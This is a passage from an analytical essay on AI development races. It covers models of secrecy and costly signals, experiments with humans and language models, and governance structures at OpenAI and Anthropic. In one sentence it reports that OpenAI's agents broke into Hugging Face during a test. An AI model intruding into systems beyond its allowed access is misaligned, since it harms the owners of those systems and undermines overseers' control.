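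Secrecy therefore does most harm in the middle range of danger, where expectations matter. When the danger is low, even full openness won't persuade a rival to pace, and when it is high enough, pacing can survive any amount of secrecy. But whatever L is, it is also an equilibrium for two firms that start level to both race, since neither can lower the danger by slowing down alone. For hidden progress, Fudenberg and Koh use a weaker test of equilibrium, which considers only departures from the starting position. They suggest that an outside evaluator working inside each company could shorten the delay, a remedy discussed under "Verification by outsiders".

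The assumption that an undeployed model is harmless is hard to accept after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. If hidden models are dangerous from the start, a secret sprint exposes the public to risk sooner and is less attractive to the company, because the risk arrives before the profit. But a hidden model that helps build its successor may give the company a larger lead than (1 − g)L, which would make cheating more attractive. The formal model leaves out both effects, so its figures for L can't be used to estimate how many weeks of secrecy real companies could tolerate.

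### Whether openness about capability calms a race

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms choose only their speed. When competitors can also cut corners on safety, learning a rival's capability can make them either more or less careful. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends the model of Armstrong and colleagues so that the side with the higher score (capability minus safety) no longer always wins. Luck also affects the outcome, to a degree set by a parameter called decisiveness, m. When m is 6, a lead of 0.1 in the score gives a 65 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of 0.5 gives 95 per cent.

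When two states learn each other's capability, they may find that they are far apart, in which case neither has much reason to take risks, or almost level, in which case both cut safety to get ahead. In the main example, where capability ranges from 0 to 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, openness is safer than secrecy if the race's decisiveness, m, is below 6 and more dangerous if it is above 6. As a race becomes less decisive, luck matters more and cutting safety helps less, so evenly matched rivals that can see each other's capability soon stop cutting safety. Under secrecy, most of the danger comes from weak states that gamble, and they change their behaviour more slowly.

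It is hard to say which case describes AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be decisive when the new technology is a further version of an existing one, and less so when researchers must search widely for an idea that works. The contest to release the next, somewhat better model looks decisive by that test, but the search for a new way to build AI does not. Openness about capability might therefore intensify the monthly competition between products while calming the longer race.

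They also consider races in which the loser's carelessness, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. Each side then takes less care, because part of the benefit goes to its rival. If both sides' safety matters equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither side knows its own or its rival's capability, each chooses 45 per cent less safety than it would if only the winner's safety mattered (provided it would have chosen less than the maximum in that case). A follower's restraint is more useful in such a race than in Fudenberg and Koh's, but harder to obtain.

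Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Secrecy about a large gap had made the race worse. The Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 was public and showed that the two countries were close, and the United States launched its own satellite in January 1958.

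These examples were chosen to fit a theory, and the missile case is more about the number of weapons than the chance of an accident. But it shows how a false claim of strength can undo any calm that secrecy might have brought. An AI company that exaggerates its progress to investors while asking its competitors to slow down may alarm those competitors in the same way.

In the main model of the working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), both sides can see the gap between them, so the model can't show whether openness itself helps. In each period, a state can deploy a technology or wait to understand it better. It can choose a powerful version that it barely understands or a weaker, safer one. Either state may learn something new in any period, so the one behind can catch up.

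If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too weak to win even by taking risks, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up, so a leader that lets its lead shrink makes the race more dangerous. But if enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it takes risks while it is behind and becomes more careful once it catches up, so a leader that waits for its rival makes everyone safer. Stafford and colleagues compare such a laggard to a runner who isn't far enough behind to give up but can win only by cutting a corner.

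Emery-Xu and colleagues reach the opposite result for a decisive, open race, which they find most dangerous when the two sides are level. Whether a pause that narrows a lead provokes a rival therefore depends on how much the sides fear each other's victory, how capable the follower is, and how decisive a small advantage is.

Safer technology doesn't always reduce the overall risk. In one of Stafford and colleagues' low-enmity examples, both sides always deploy their most powerful version if it has less than about a 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time it is used. Just above 17 per cent, the laggard holds back until it has caught up, and above about 20 per cent neither side uses its most powerful version while both are still learning. Reducing the danger from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore raise the overall risk, because both sides would go back to always deploying their most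 powerful version. If a leader gives away its safety methods, its rivals may use them to move faster.

A leader might get more by trading its knowledge for a laggard's restraint. *The IAEA Solution*, a related model, describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcement. When the rewards of being first are high, the size of the gap between the two determines whether such a pact can prevent a race.

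### Races between people, and between language models

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Domingos and Han, tested some of this with 338 people recruited online, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company and chose in every round between safe development, which moved it forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2.

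Unsafe choices carried a risk only for the winner, who could lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this loss was proportional to the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

In the planned comparison, participants chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent. Their risk preferences, measured in an earlier task, did not predict their choices. Domingos and Han later added the group with a 10 per cent maximum risk, whose members chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time.

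Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not planned to test. In the clearest one, participants who had just chosen safely were more likely to make an unsafe choice in the next round if their opponent had chosen unsafely. The opponent's unsafe choice multiplied the odds by about 1.8, enough to raise a probability of 50 per cent to 65 per cent.

The effect in the paper's title is smaller and less certain. When both players had just chosen safely, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.3 times as high for each step a participant was behind, equivalent to a rise from 50 to 57 per cent. This was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out each participant's first choice (p = 0.11). After making an unsafe choice themselves, participants who were behind were no more likely to choose unsafely again, and if anything those who were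 ahead took more risks. In a separate analysis that allowed for some pairs being more reckless overall than others, both the response to the opponent and the effect of position fell just short of significance. "Drives" is therefore too strong a word, as Domingos and Han partly concede when they warn that these associations do not isolate cause and effect.

The rules also let a player win the whole prize with a lead of only half a step. Two players who always chose safely for nine rounds would earn 59 points each. If one of them made a single unsafe choice, that player's expected earnings would rise to about 103 points, even with a maximum risk of 60 per cent. People could therefore have chosen unsafe development for the higher expected earnings alone, without being afraid of anything.

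Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models and compared 420 records of their play with 340 from human participants. Over the first five rounds, people made unsafe choices 56 per cent of the time. The models ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 per cent. Each model showed a narrow range of behaviour, whereas people showed all eleven patterns that the researchers identified.

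Falling behind had no consistent effect on the models. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 33 per cent of the time when last and 20 per cent when leading. If its instructions described the company's executive as a risk-taker, it chose unsafe development more often when leading than when last, perhaps because players that take more risks are more likely to lead. GPT-5.4-nano barely responded to its position. Across the models tested this way, describing the executive as the most daring rather than the most cautious raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

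Pham and colleagues also doubt that language models always understand the game. A small model they tested separately recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a round had changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. They did not run that full test on the seven models in the comparison. A simulated race like this is better evidence about prompts and models than about how the heads of AI companies would behave.

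The human experiment is more informative. It suggests that people may respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves, even when they have no history with the rival and only a few pounds at stake. But it can't show how strongly a company would respond. A company decides over months, through executives, boards and investors, and it faces several rivals at once and can talk to them. The small stakes could make participants more reckless than a company would be, since losing £2 matters little to them, or less reckless, since their careers don't depend on winning.

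Participants could also see each other's choices, progress and accumulated risk after every round, so the experiment did not test the effects of secrecy. More importantly, a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so one player's caution did not make the other safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a rival might slow down only because the danger is shared.

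## Costly signals of caution

Competitors learn little from an announcement of caution, which any developer can make, but they may learn more from what the developer gives up. The economist Michael Spence explained how such signals work in 1973, using education as his example. Suppose that employers can't tell able applicants from the rest, and that a degree teaches nothing useful but takes able people less effort to earn. If employers pay graduates somewhat more, the extra pay may be worth the effort only to able people. Employers can then tell from the degree who is able.

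A degree is evidence of a worker's ability only because more able people can earn one with less effort. If it took everyone the same effort, either everyone would want one or nobody would. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) quotes Spence's definition of this kind of signal as an activity whose cost varies with the quality of what the seller offers, regardless of how the buyer responds. An AI developer's sacrifice, however large, therefore gives rivals no evidence of its sincerity if a less sincere company would have made the same sacrifice.

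### How long a delay has to be

Suppose a developer delays a model to show its rivals that it is cautious. A sincere developer will keep holding back if its rivals do the same, while a pretender wants them to slow down so that it can pull ahead. Assume that being believed is worth 60 to either one, the same as a developer's gain in the earlier two-company illustration when both companies went from racing (−30) to holding back (30). Each week of delay lowers the sincere developer's payoff by 5 and the pretender's by 12. Both lose sales, but only the sincere developer spends the week on safety work that it values. These numbers are also illustrative.

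The pretender will accept a delay of up to 5 weeks, since 60/12 = 5, and the sincere developer will accept up to 12. A rival that sees a delay of 5 to 12 weeks can therefore conclude that the developer is sincere. Either kind of developer would accept a shorter delay, so a rival would learn nothing from it. With a delay of more than 12 weeks, even the sincere developer would lose more than it gained. The sincere developer does best with the shortest delay that works, 5 weeks, which loses it 25 and leaves it 35 better off.

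In general, a delay of t weeks separates the two if

(sincere developer's weekly cost) × t ≤ its gain from being believed, and
(pretender's weekly cost) × t ≥ its gain from being believed.

A delay can meet both conditions only if the ratio of the pretender's weekly cost to the sincere developer's is at least as large as the ratio of the pretender's gain to the sincere developer's. Here the pretender's weekly cost is 2.4 times as high and the gains are equal, so a wide range of delays meets both conditions.

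A signal can also be useful without perfectly separating sincere developers from pretenders. In the earlier illustration, the rival held back once it thought restraint more than 50 per cent likely. Suppose it starts at 30 per cent and expects every sincere developer to delay, but only three in ten pretenders to do so. Seeing a delay then raises its estimate to about 59 per cent, which is enough for it to hold back.

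This assumes that the delay costs the pretender as much as the rival thinks. A company that postpones a release while secretly training the next model loses sales but falls only slightly behind its competitors. If secrecy reduced the pretender's cost from 12 to 4 a week, it would accept a delay of 15 weeks, longer than the sincere developer would accept.

### When a pretender has more to gain

In Spence's example, higher pay is worth roughly the same to every applicant. In a race, being believed may be worth more to a pretender than to a sincere developer, because the pretender can then race against a rival that has slowed down. If being believed is worth 120 to the pretender, a delay must reach 10 weeks to deter it. The sincere developer would still accept that delay, but it now costs 50 of the 60 the developer gains. If a week also costs the sincere developer 8 instead of 5, it will delay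 for at most seven and a half weeks, which is too short to deter the pretender. The signal fails in this case because the pretender's weekly cost is only one and a half times the sincere developer's, while its gain is twice as large.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) prove a more extreme version of this result for states. They ask how the United States could convince an adversary that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten the adversary's survival. In their model, the adversary can start a preventive war that costs each side c. A restrained United States would gain nothing from dominating the adversary, and an aggressive one would gain V. The United States can first pay an unrecoverable cost to show that it is restrained.

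A restrained United States would accept a loss of up to c to avoid the war. An aggressive one would accept up to c + V, because peace also gives it the chance to dominate later. Any loss large enough to deter the aggressive state also deters the restrained one, so no loss of this kind can distinguish the two. In the delay example, both lose the same amount each week, and the pretender has more to gain.

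Patell and Guest's result may be too pessimistic for companies. In their model, a restrained state gains from being trusted only because it avoids an attack. A cautious AI developer gains because a rival that trusts it slows down, which reduces a danger they share. In the two-company illustration, that gain was 60. A company that only pretended to be cautious, and gave no weight to disaster, would gain just 30, because its chance of winning a prize of 100 would rise from 0.5 to 0.8. A delay of two and a half weeks would be enough to deter it from pretending.

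Whether pretenders gain more than sincere developers depends largely on how valuable a lead is. A moderate sacrifice could be convincing if a head start of a few months brings only a few months' extra sales. But if AI that helps build its successor can turn that head start into a permanent advantage, a pretender would accept almost any delay that made its rivals wait too.

### Four kinds of cost

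The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal in 1997. A sender can sink costs, by giving up something now that it can't recover, or tie its hands, by arranging to lose something later if it breaks its promise. Quek adds two more by asking when the sender incurs the cost and whether its later conduct affects that cost. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner for the Georgetown University policy research centre CSET, applies all four to AI.

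| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Does its later conduct change the cost? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Building facilities to test AI models |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | Accounting for the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, keeping its word offsets some of the cost | Investing in models that people can interpret more easily |
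| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | Promising publicly to test models |

A sunk cost can show what a developer is like, but it doesn't change what the developer will want to do next. Once a company has built a testing centre, the money is gone whether or not it uses the centre, and racing is as attractive as before.

A delay is partly an instalment cost. Quek observes that a government announcing a new military base abroad has not yet paid anything. It pays for construction later and for upkeep over many years. Similarly, a developer that announces a six-week delay has given up nothing on the first day and can still change its mind. Quek adds that a sender able to stop paying its instalments may also need to tie its hands before anyone believes it. A rival therefore has more reason to believe the developer in the fifth week of a delay than on the day of the announcement.

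Quek illustrates reducible costs with bomb shelters. A government that builds them spends money now, but a later war would cost it less, so its threat to fight becomes more believable. A sender that wants to signal restraint instead needs a cost it can recover by holding back. A developer that invests heavily in interpretable models might recover the money from customers who need to understand how an AI system reached its answer. It would lose some of that investment if it later switched to faster models that nobody understood.

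Patell and Guest suggest doing this more directly through escrow, in which a third party holds assets and returns them only if the owner keeps its word. The United States might keep some of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, knowing that its hosts could seize or destroy them. If the escrow has a fixed end date, however, an aggressive state could wait to get its property back and attack the next day. The right amount is also hard to set, because a sum that looks enormous today could be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer. A country with overwhelming power might also take its assets back by force. A company would probably find that harder than a state would, because courts could enforce the arrangement against it.

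Tied hands can influence a rival even if they don't reveal who is sincere. In Patell and Guest's main model, aggressive and non-aggressive states make the same promise, because both want to avoid war. But if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least V, even the aggressive state keeps it, so the adversary can rely on the promise without knowing which kind of state made it. Similarly, a strong enough penalty would make an AI developer's motives matter less to a competitor, whereas a costly delay is useful mainly as evidence of those motives.

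The penalty for abandoning restraint must still apply if the developer changes its mind. AI companies usually bind themselves through public pledges and corporate structures, which later sections examine. One weakness is that a developer can rewrite its own promise, as Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 shows.

There is some evidence about how people respond to the four kinds of signal. In December 2017, Quek asked 1,707 American adults to read about a country that threatened war over a piece of territory, and then to rate how likely it was to carry out the threat. Each participant read about only one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly.

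Sunk, instalment and tied-hands costs made the threat more credible only when they were high, while reducible costs did so even when they were low. If competitors think the same way, a developer that makes several small sacrifices may gain no credibility from any of them.

The experiment concerned threats, and its participants had nothing at stake. Quek cites another study in which elite respondents judged costly signals much as the public did, which slightly strengthens the case for applying the results to chief executives. An earlier experiment by Quek is more discouraging. Participants assigned a strong resolve were more likely to pay a sunk cost, so the signal carried information about their resolve, but recipients were just as likely to give way whether or not they received it.

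### Why caution is harder to prove than resolve

Most research on costly signals, including Fearon's, is about showing a willingness to fight. Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that reassurance, in which a state tries to show that its aims are compatible with another state's, is usually harder.

A government that intends to fight can threaten war in public without harming itself, because it would lose face only by backing down, which it doesn't plan to do. A peaceful government rarely has such an easy way to show its intentions. If it reduces its army to reassure one neighbour, it becomes weaker against every other country, however honest it is. Similarly, an AI developer that pauses loses customers to all its competitors, including any that were never going to respond.

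In the delay example, this makes each week of delay more harmful to the sincere developer and so shortens the longest delay it will accept. It also makes pretending easier, because a pretender needs to copy only small gestures if those are all that sincere developers will make.

Reassurance tends to be least informative when it requires the least sacrifice. Yoder points out that a state reveals little by buying only defensive weapons when these are also the most efficient ones, because many hostile states would buy them too. Patell and Guest make a similar point about research on getting AI models to behave as specified. Developers and governments want such models anyway, so funding the research is weak evidence of their restraint. By this reasoning, a developer that gives up a profitable product should reassure a competitor more than one that expands research which also improves its products.

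Equal sacrifices can also be uninformative. Yoder argues that an arms control agreement is a credible sign of good intentions only if it favours the other side, because a hostile state would also sign one that strengthened its own position. If a leading AI company proposes an equal pause for everyone, the pause would preserve its lead. The company may be sincere, but one that cared only about staying ahead could make the same proposal.

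Changes in power make the problem worse. A rising state has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, whatever it plans to do later, because open hostility could provoke stronger countries into stopping its rise. Yoder uses this to explain why American observers in the early 2000s found it hard to judge China's intentions. China was cooperating with international institutions, but it would have done the same if it hoped to overturn them later. A rising state that threatens war doesn't have this difficulty, because growing power will only make it more willing to fight.

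Competitors could have the same suspicion about an AI company that expects its next model to put it far ahead. While the company still depends on partners and faces strong competition, its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it would behave with a large lead.

Patell and Guest add that intentions can change. In their model, a restrained state becomes aggressive with some probability before it gains its decisive lead. Even after a convincing signal, the adversary refrains from war only if that probability is no higher than the loss from war divided by the loss from being dominated. If domination is 20 times as bad as war, the adversary will tolerate at most a 5 per cent chance of a change. The possibility of a new chief executive or owner could create the same doubt about an AI developer, even if competitors trust its present leaders.

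Rivals may also be unsure how far a developer's caution extends. Yoder argues that a state with hostile aims wants other states to treat its friendly acts as evidence about the issues they care about most, and to think its unfriendly acts concern only minor issues. In bargaining, by contrast, a state usually wants to reveal which issues it cares about most, because it hopes to win concessions on them. When a developer withholds a model because of its hacking ability, a competitor can't easily tell whether the developer is cautious about powerful AI in general or only about hacking.

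Yoder doesn't conclude that reassurance is impossible, and Patell and Guest think it becomes more feasible when the adversary is uncertain about the threat. An adversary that doubts whether a decisive AI lead is possible, or whether the United States will get one, needs less persuading than one that is sure of both. If the adversary expects to catch up in a few years, the reassurance only has to last until then. Likewise, a small signal could influence a developer that already thinks its competitor is probably sincere.

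### What Anthropic's delay of Claude meant

CSET's report includes a case study contrasting how OpenAI and Anthropic signalled their intentions when they released large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. With GPT-4 it published a system card, a document describing the model's risks and what the company had done about them. Anthropic had developed Claude before ChatGPT came out but did not release it to the public until March 2023.

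Imbrie, Daniels and Toner interpreted both decisions as signals. In their account, the system card showed a concern for safety, but the rush that followed ChatGPT's launch overshadowed it. They saw Anthropic's delay as a costly signal of restraint, because the company gave up possible revenue to avoid adding to that rush. They classed the lost revenue as an instalment cost.

Toner was also a member of OpenAI's board. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected that the report criticised his company while praising a competitor, and he tried to have her removed. In November 2023 the board, including Toner, dismissed Altman. He returned within days and she left the board. The report was only one part of that conflict, but Altman's objection is some evidence of how competitors receive such signals. He treated the comparison with Anthropic as a threat to OpenAI's reputation, and there is no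 sign that it persuaded him to slow down.

Anthropic's delay also has other possible explanations. A young company might hold back a chatbot because it isn't finished or because it lacks the computing power to serve millions of people. It might also prefer to see how the public, the press and regulators react to another company's chatbot first, like the firms that enter late in Choi and colleagues' model. The timing doesn't show which explanation is right, because a company that wanted to avoid starting a race and one that wanted to learn from OpenAI's mistakes would both have waited for OpenAI to go first.

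Suppose an observer thought Anthropic was equally likely to be sincere or insincere. If a sincere company would have delayed with a probability of 90 per cent, and an insincere one would have delayed for other reasons with a probability of 60 per cent, the delay should raise the observer's estimate that Anthropic is sincere only from 50 to 60 per cent. The delay would be evidence of sincerity, but much weaker evidence than the lost revenue suggests.

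The delay may not have hidden much from OpenAI, the competitor that mattered most. According to some unconfirmed accounts, people there knew how capable Claude was before its release, and this may have encouraged them to launch ChatGPT. If so, Anthropic gave up the benefits of an earlier release, but its model still increased the pressure on OpenAI.

Observers also disagreed about what the delay implied for Anthropic's future releases. Some took it as evidence of a policy to stay slightly behind the most capable models and felt misled when Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024. Others thought the company had only ever meant to keep up with the leaders.

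*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) helps explain such misunderstandings. In its simplest model, one player sees whether a coin has landed heads or tails and sends one of two messages to another player, who has to guess the result. The messages have no meaning at first. They acquire meanings over repeated games because both players do better when they understand each other. A developer and its rival have much less reason to agree on what a delay means, and they have had only a few delays to learn from.

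Rosenstock also argues that a company can't choose which of its actions others treat as signals. Anything visible may count, including what the company doesn't do. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that not all signals are intentional, and that companies may think about the costs differently from governments. A company may see delaying a product as an ordinary business decision, while competitors study the delay for evidence of the company's plans.

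Once people start to reward a signal, companies have a reason to fake it. If employees and officials praised every delay as responsible, a company whose model was late for technical reasons would be tempted to attribute the delay to caution. Rosenstock describes the resulting dilemma, in which developers can send some signals without changing their behaviour, but costly signals may be incompatible with commercial success. Her paper offers a framework but no measurements, so it can't show whether any signal is costly enough to be credible while remaining commercially viable. It suggests that a costly and honest signal is more likely to last if customers, employees or governments reward the companies that send it.

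A developer can make a delayed release a clearer signal of caution by ruling out other explanations for the delay. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* reports that when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it also published a 244-page system card for the model. The card made it hard for a competitor to believe that the model was unfinished. But Anthropic gave selected technology partners access, so a sceptic could still question how much revenue it had given up.

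### Warnings that look like tactics

A cautious developer may want to convince its rivals both that it is holding back and that the technology is dangerous. It may have test results that they haven't seen. But a developer that is only pretending to be cautious would also want to frighten its rivals, so that they slow down.

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examines this problem with two competing laboratories. Each laboratory has a private system that warns it early of danger. The laboratory then decides whether to begin a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. If one laboratory suspects the other of exaggerating, the two won't act together even when the evidence is accurate.

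The model produces what the paper calls a hysteresis trap. Each laboratory fears losing its place in the race, so it sets too high a risk threshold for acting. Even a compelling warning then fails to start a joint response.

In the model, a laboratory can also damage its own credibility by sharing evidence selectively to make a danger look more severe. Suppose, in an example not taken from the paper, that a laboratory runs 20 independent tests on a safe AI model, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one alarm is about 64 per cent. A competitor that knows the laboratory will publish only the alarming results should therefore give little weight to a single alarm. If the laboratory had committed to publishing all 20 results, the same alarm would be easier to interpret.

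According to the paper, a warning is most credible when rivals are close to being able to verify the evidence. A company that is a year behind can't repeat a test on a model it doesn't yet have, so it has to take the leader's word for the danger, even though the leader would benefit if its rival slowed down. Warnings probably work better between companies at a similar level, because they can check each other's claims more easily. However, these companies may also have more to lose by pausing.

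A developer can support its warning by acting on it first. Stopping work on its own model because of a test result delays the developer, and a company that had invented the danger might not accept that delay. However, stopping distinguishes honest warnings from false ones only if a company giving a false warning would lose more by stopping than it would gain. A leader that could stop for two weeks and persuade its rivals to stop for six might benefit from a false alarm.

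Even a warning that everyone believes may not slow the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* considers a "warning shot", a limited disaster that convinces companies the technology is more dangerous than they thought. In its model, this has little effect as long as the winner takes almost everything, because companies are still under pressure to deploy before a rival does. It can even speed up the race if each company thinks it is more likely than its rival to build the technology safely. The warning makes a lasting difference only if the disaster is severe enough to lead to new rules that change what companies gain or lose, such as liability for damage or an obligation to share extraordinary profits.

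## Governance structures that make caution hard to reverse

Even after a long, expensive delay, a developer can immediately go back to racing. To make that less likely, it might hand some decisions to people who don't profit from speed, or accept a supervisor that it can't dismiss. A competitor can judge any such arrangement by asking what triggers the restraint, who can waive it, what those people would lose by waiving it, and whether the competitor could tell that they had done so.

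An ordinary board resolution does badly on this test. Suppose a company's directors resolve to stop training if a model learns to break into well-defended computer networks. The trigger is fairly clear, but the same directors can repeal the rule in private at their next meeting, without penalty. A board that can make a rule can nearly always repeal it, and it will have the strongest reasons to do so just after the trigger is met, because that is when the rule starts to cost the company money.

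Giving a second body a veto makes a restraint harder to lift only if that body might decide differently from the first. If each body has a 50 per cent chance of voting to lift the restraint, and they decide independently, the chance that both do is 25 per cent. If the two have the same members, the chance remains 50 per cent.

Investors and employees who own shares often want such rules lifted, since a delay can reduce the value of their shares. Even without a vote, investors can apply pressure by refusing to provide the next round of funding, and employees can do so by leaving for a competitor.

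### OpenAI's promise to a rival, and the board that gave way

OpenAI's 2018 charter promised competitors that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. A typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president for research, wrote most of the charter, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

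OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival close to building AGI, and to assist it instead, could have mattered a good deal if rivals had believed it. A leader that expects help from its nearest competitor has less reason to hurry. The promise would also leave fewer teams in the race, which is usually safer in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But OpenAI would judge whether a rival shared its values and how close that rival was to AGI, so it could decline to help without formally waiving the promise, and nobody could prove a breach. Anthropic, whose founders all came from OpenAI, would be an obvious candidate for assistance, but the two companies have competed throughout.

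A harder test came at OpenAI in November 2023. The directors of its nonprofit, which controlled the commercial business, chose their own successors and had no duty to make money for investors. According to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), they dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, apparently at least in part because they worried that his haste to sell products was creating safety risks. Microsoft, which held 49 per cent of the business, pressed for his return and then offered jobs to him and his colleagues. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to follow him there. One executive told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die, and a director replied that its destruction could be consistent with the board's mission. Five days after dismissing Altman, the board agreed to his return.

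OpenAI's charter was unchanged, and its board had lost none of its powers. The directors could still have kept Altman out, but almost no staff would have remained. A competitor assessing who can waive a restraint should therefore also count people who have no vote but can make the restraint worthless by leaving. TIME notes that OpenAI's staff held valuable equity.

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have let self-appointed guardians override investors for the sake of a mission sharply at odds with profit. The first was the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. In 2021 its independent directors decided not to renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Its parent company, Unilever, then gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling there permanently. Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians can do too much as well as too little, because at both Ben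 & Jerry's and OpenAI they endangered investors and set back their own cause. OpenAI's board wanted a safer company, but the company lost most of the directors and researchers who cared most about safety.

These cases suggest that the people hurt by a veto may go around it, even if investors can't remove it. If so, a competitor might have more reason to rely on a milder restraint that staff and investors will tolerate. But two failures are not much evidence, and neither group of guardians was enforcing a clear rule announced in advance.

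### The part of OpenAI's structure that it can't change alone

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its nonprofit into a shareholder without control. SoftBank had made new funding conditional on OpenAI becoming a more conventional company with no cap on profits. But OpenAI had begun as a charity, so it needed approval from the attorneys general of Delaware and California. After talks with them, OpenAI abandoned the plan to end the nonprofit's control, and in October 2025 they accepted a revised structure.

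OpenAI is the best example so far of a leading developer that outsiders have prevented from loosening its own restraints. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 per cent of the company and appoints all its directors. On safety and security matters, the company's charter requires the directors to consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, not stockholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand extra safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Fried and Reiter report that the attorneys general insisted on these conditions.

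Judged by the four questions, the structure protects the committee's power to veto a model but not its willingness to use that power. OpenAI would probably need the attorneys general to agree before it could abolish the veto, and a competitor would likely hear about the change. But no particular event obliges the committee to use the veto. Its members can waive restraint by approving a model, they lose nothing by doing so, and outsiders may never learn that they considered stopping it.

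The committee is also not very independent of the company. When the new structure began, all but one of the Foundation's directors sat on the company's board, although the committee's chair is not allowed to. According to Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, Altman selected the current board. A second vote adds little if the same people would vote the same way on both boards.

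The attorneys general could intervene if the Foundation neglected its mission. Fried and Reiter doubt these officials would have the will, means or political influence to do it well, and think hardly anyone else could sue. Fried also told Gioino he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement should its structure make it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable valuation.

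### Anthropic's trust before the listing

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says this status gives the company's board legal latitude.

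Under Delaware law, a director of a public benefit corporation who is informed and has no conflict of interest satisfies the duty to balance unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve the decision. A stockholder would therefore struggle to win a lawsuit over either a pause or the decision to end it, and members of the public can't sue over the balance at all. Public benefit corporation status doesn't set any condition that triggers caution, and directors can give up caution without waiving anything. The status gives competitors only the modest assurance that Anthropic's directors can't claim the law forces them to race.

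The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of those directors. It has up to five trustees, who own no stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. The trust can't stop a training run. It also can't dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, though the directors it elects presumably could.

The Trust's appointees first made up a majority of the board on 14 April 2026. According to Kingston, a professor of business ethics, they lost it 38 days later, when one of them, Jay Kreps, stepped down and left the board evenly divided. Fried and Reiter count Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, among the Trust's appointees then, so by their count the majority of four included a senior executive. That majority also fell short of the 61 per cent that some board decisions could require unless a director chosen by investors agreed.

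Kingston also worried about who the trustees were. The original five included Paul Christiano, the founder of an AI alignment research centre. By mid-2026 the trustees were a global health leader (Neil Buddy Shah), a foreign policy expert (Richard Fontaine) and the economist Ben Bernanke. A rival might wonder whether they would recognise the technical evidence that should make them act, though they may be excellent at overseeing a company. The Trust already existed when Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge in February 2026, but its appointees did not yet have their majority.

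Until the listing, a large enough majority of stockholders could also amend the Trust without the trustees' consent. The Trust's legal advisers called this power "a kind of failsafe" in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The required majority would grow over time, as the technology became more powerful and the need for commitment increased. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

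Fried and Reiter defend the failsafe, which they call a kill switch. They expect investors not to use it when humanity is really at risk, if only because they fear public criticism, and to use it when guardians behave unreasonably. They may be right, but the kill switch can have an effect without being used. Fried told Gioino that he would expect the guardians to back off from a plan investors strongly opposed. Investors would then have waived the restraint without a vote, and a competitor would have nothing to observe.

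### What the stock market listing changed

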